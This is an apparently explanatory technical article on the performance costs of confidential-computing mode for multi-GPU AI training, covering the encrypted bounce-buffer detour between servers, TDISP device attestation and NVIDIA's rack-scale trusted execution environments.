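Eight B200s have 1,464 GB of memory, enough to hold a model with 70 billion weights and some activations, but they are too slow to train such a model from scratch. Asad and Grunseid measured 550 trillion operations per second per GPU in CC mode. At that speed, one eight-GPU server would need about three years to train the model on a trillion tokens, though it could fine-tune it on a few billion tokens in days.

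Larger jobs need several servers, and there CC mode removes an important shortcut. Normally, a network card can read gradients directly from a GPU's memory and write them into the memory of a GPU on another server. This technique, GPUDirect RDMA, does not work in CC mode. According to Asad and Grunseid, the data have to take a detour:

1. The first GPU encrypts the gradients and sends them to the confidential virtual machine on its own server.
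2. That virtual machine decrypts them, encrypts them again for the network and sends them to the virtual machine on the other server.
3. The second virtual machine decrypts them and passes them to its GPU over another encrypted connection.

Data on both connections between a GPU and its processor passes through bounce buffers at about 10 GB per second. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the processor to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one server.

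Suppose two servers, each with eight GPUs, train the model with 8 billion weights. Each server first sums its gradients over NVLink, so that every GPU holds an eighth of the total, or 2 GB. Each GPU then exchanges its 2 GB with a partner on the other server. If each GPU has a 50 GB/s network card, a direct exchange takes 0.04 seconds. With the detour, the data take 0.2 seconds to leave the first GPU and another 0.2 seconds to enter the second, plus the time for network encryption.

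The software can overlap some of these transfers with each other and with the backward pass. A larger batch also reduces the relative overhead, because it adds computation but no gradient data. With 8,192 tokens per GPU, the arithmetic takes about 0.2 seconds, so the detour could more than double the step time. With ten times as many tokens, it would add at most about a fifth, not counting the network encryption. Protected training over several servers therefore looks possible but slow for small batches. These figures are estimates, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

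### What TDISP would change

TDISP would remove the reason for the detour by letting verified devices access the virtual machine's private memory. Gu and colleagues describe how a device earns that access:

1. The host asks the device to identify itself, and the device answers with signed evidence of its identity and firmware.
2. A trusted module on the processor checks this evidence against its security rules and passes it to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision.
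3. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the processor records it in a protected table and lets it read and write private memory directly.

A companion standard, IDE, covers hardware encryption of the PCIe connection. Any PCIe switch between the GPU and the processor must let the encrypted traffic through.

Within one server, TDISP would speed up training data transfers and reduce the overhead of keeping optimizer state in CPU memory. It would not affect NVLink traffic, which already has its own encryption, so the slowdown from all-reduces would remain.

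The benefit would be greater between servers. If the network card also supported TDISP, it could again exchange data directly with the GPU. But the customer would also have to trust the card and its firmware, and the card would need to encrypt the gradients before sending them. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a future possibility and did not test it.

### Whole racks as one protected machine

NVIDIA's other approach is to connect more GPUs with encrypted NVLink. At CES in January 2026, the company presented its Vera Rubin NVL72 as the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The protected area covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. According to VentureBeat, each GPU has 3.6 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as in the previous generation of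 racks.

A rack of this kind could train much larger models without sending gradients over a network. If each of its 72 GPUs had only the 183 GB of a B200, the rack would have about 13 TB of memory. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough for a model with roughly 800 billion weights, not counting the memory needed for activations.

In October 2026, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing protection to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. The Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026) also describes Confidential Bare Metal, a new option that lets developers of advanced models run their own software on another company's dedicated servers while protecting the model and data from that company.

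NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for the Vera Rubin rack but gives no training times, and its published benchmarks for eight-GPU Blackwell systems cover only inference. As of December 2026, there appear to be no public results for protected training on a whole rack or on several servers. The eight-GPU measurements don't reliably predict performance in either case. An all-reduce in a single ring takes 142 passes over 72 GPUs, compared with 14 over eight, so fixed delays could matter more, although software can reduce the number of passes by summing within smaller groups first. Training that needs several racks would also have to send data over a network again.
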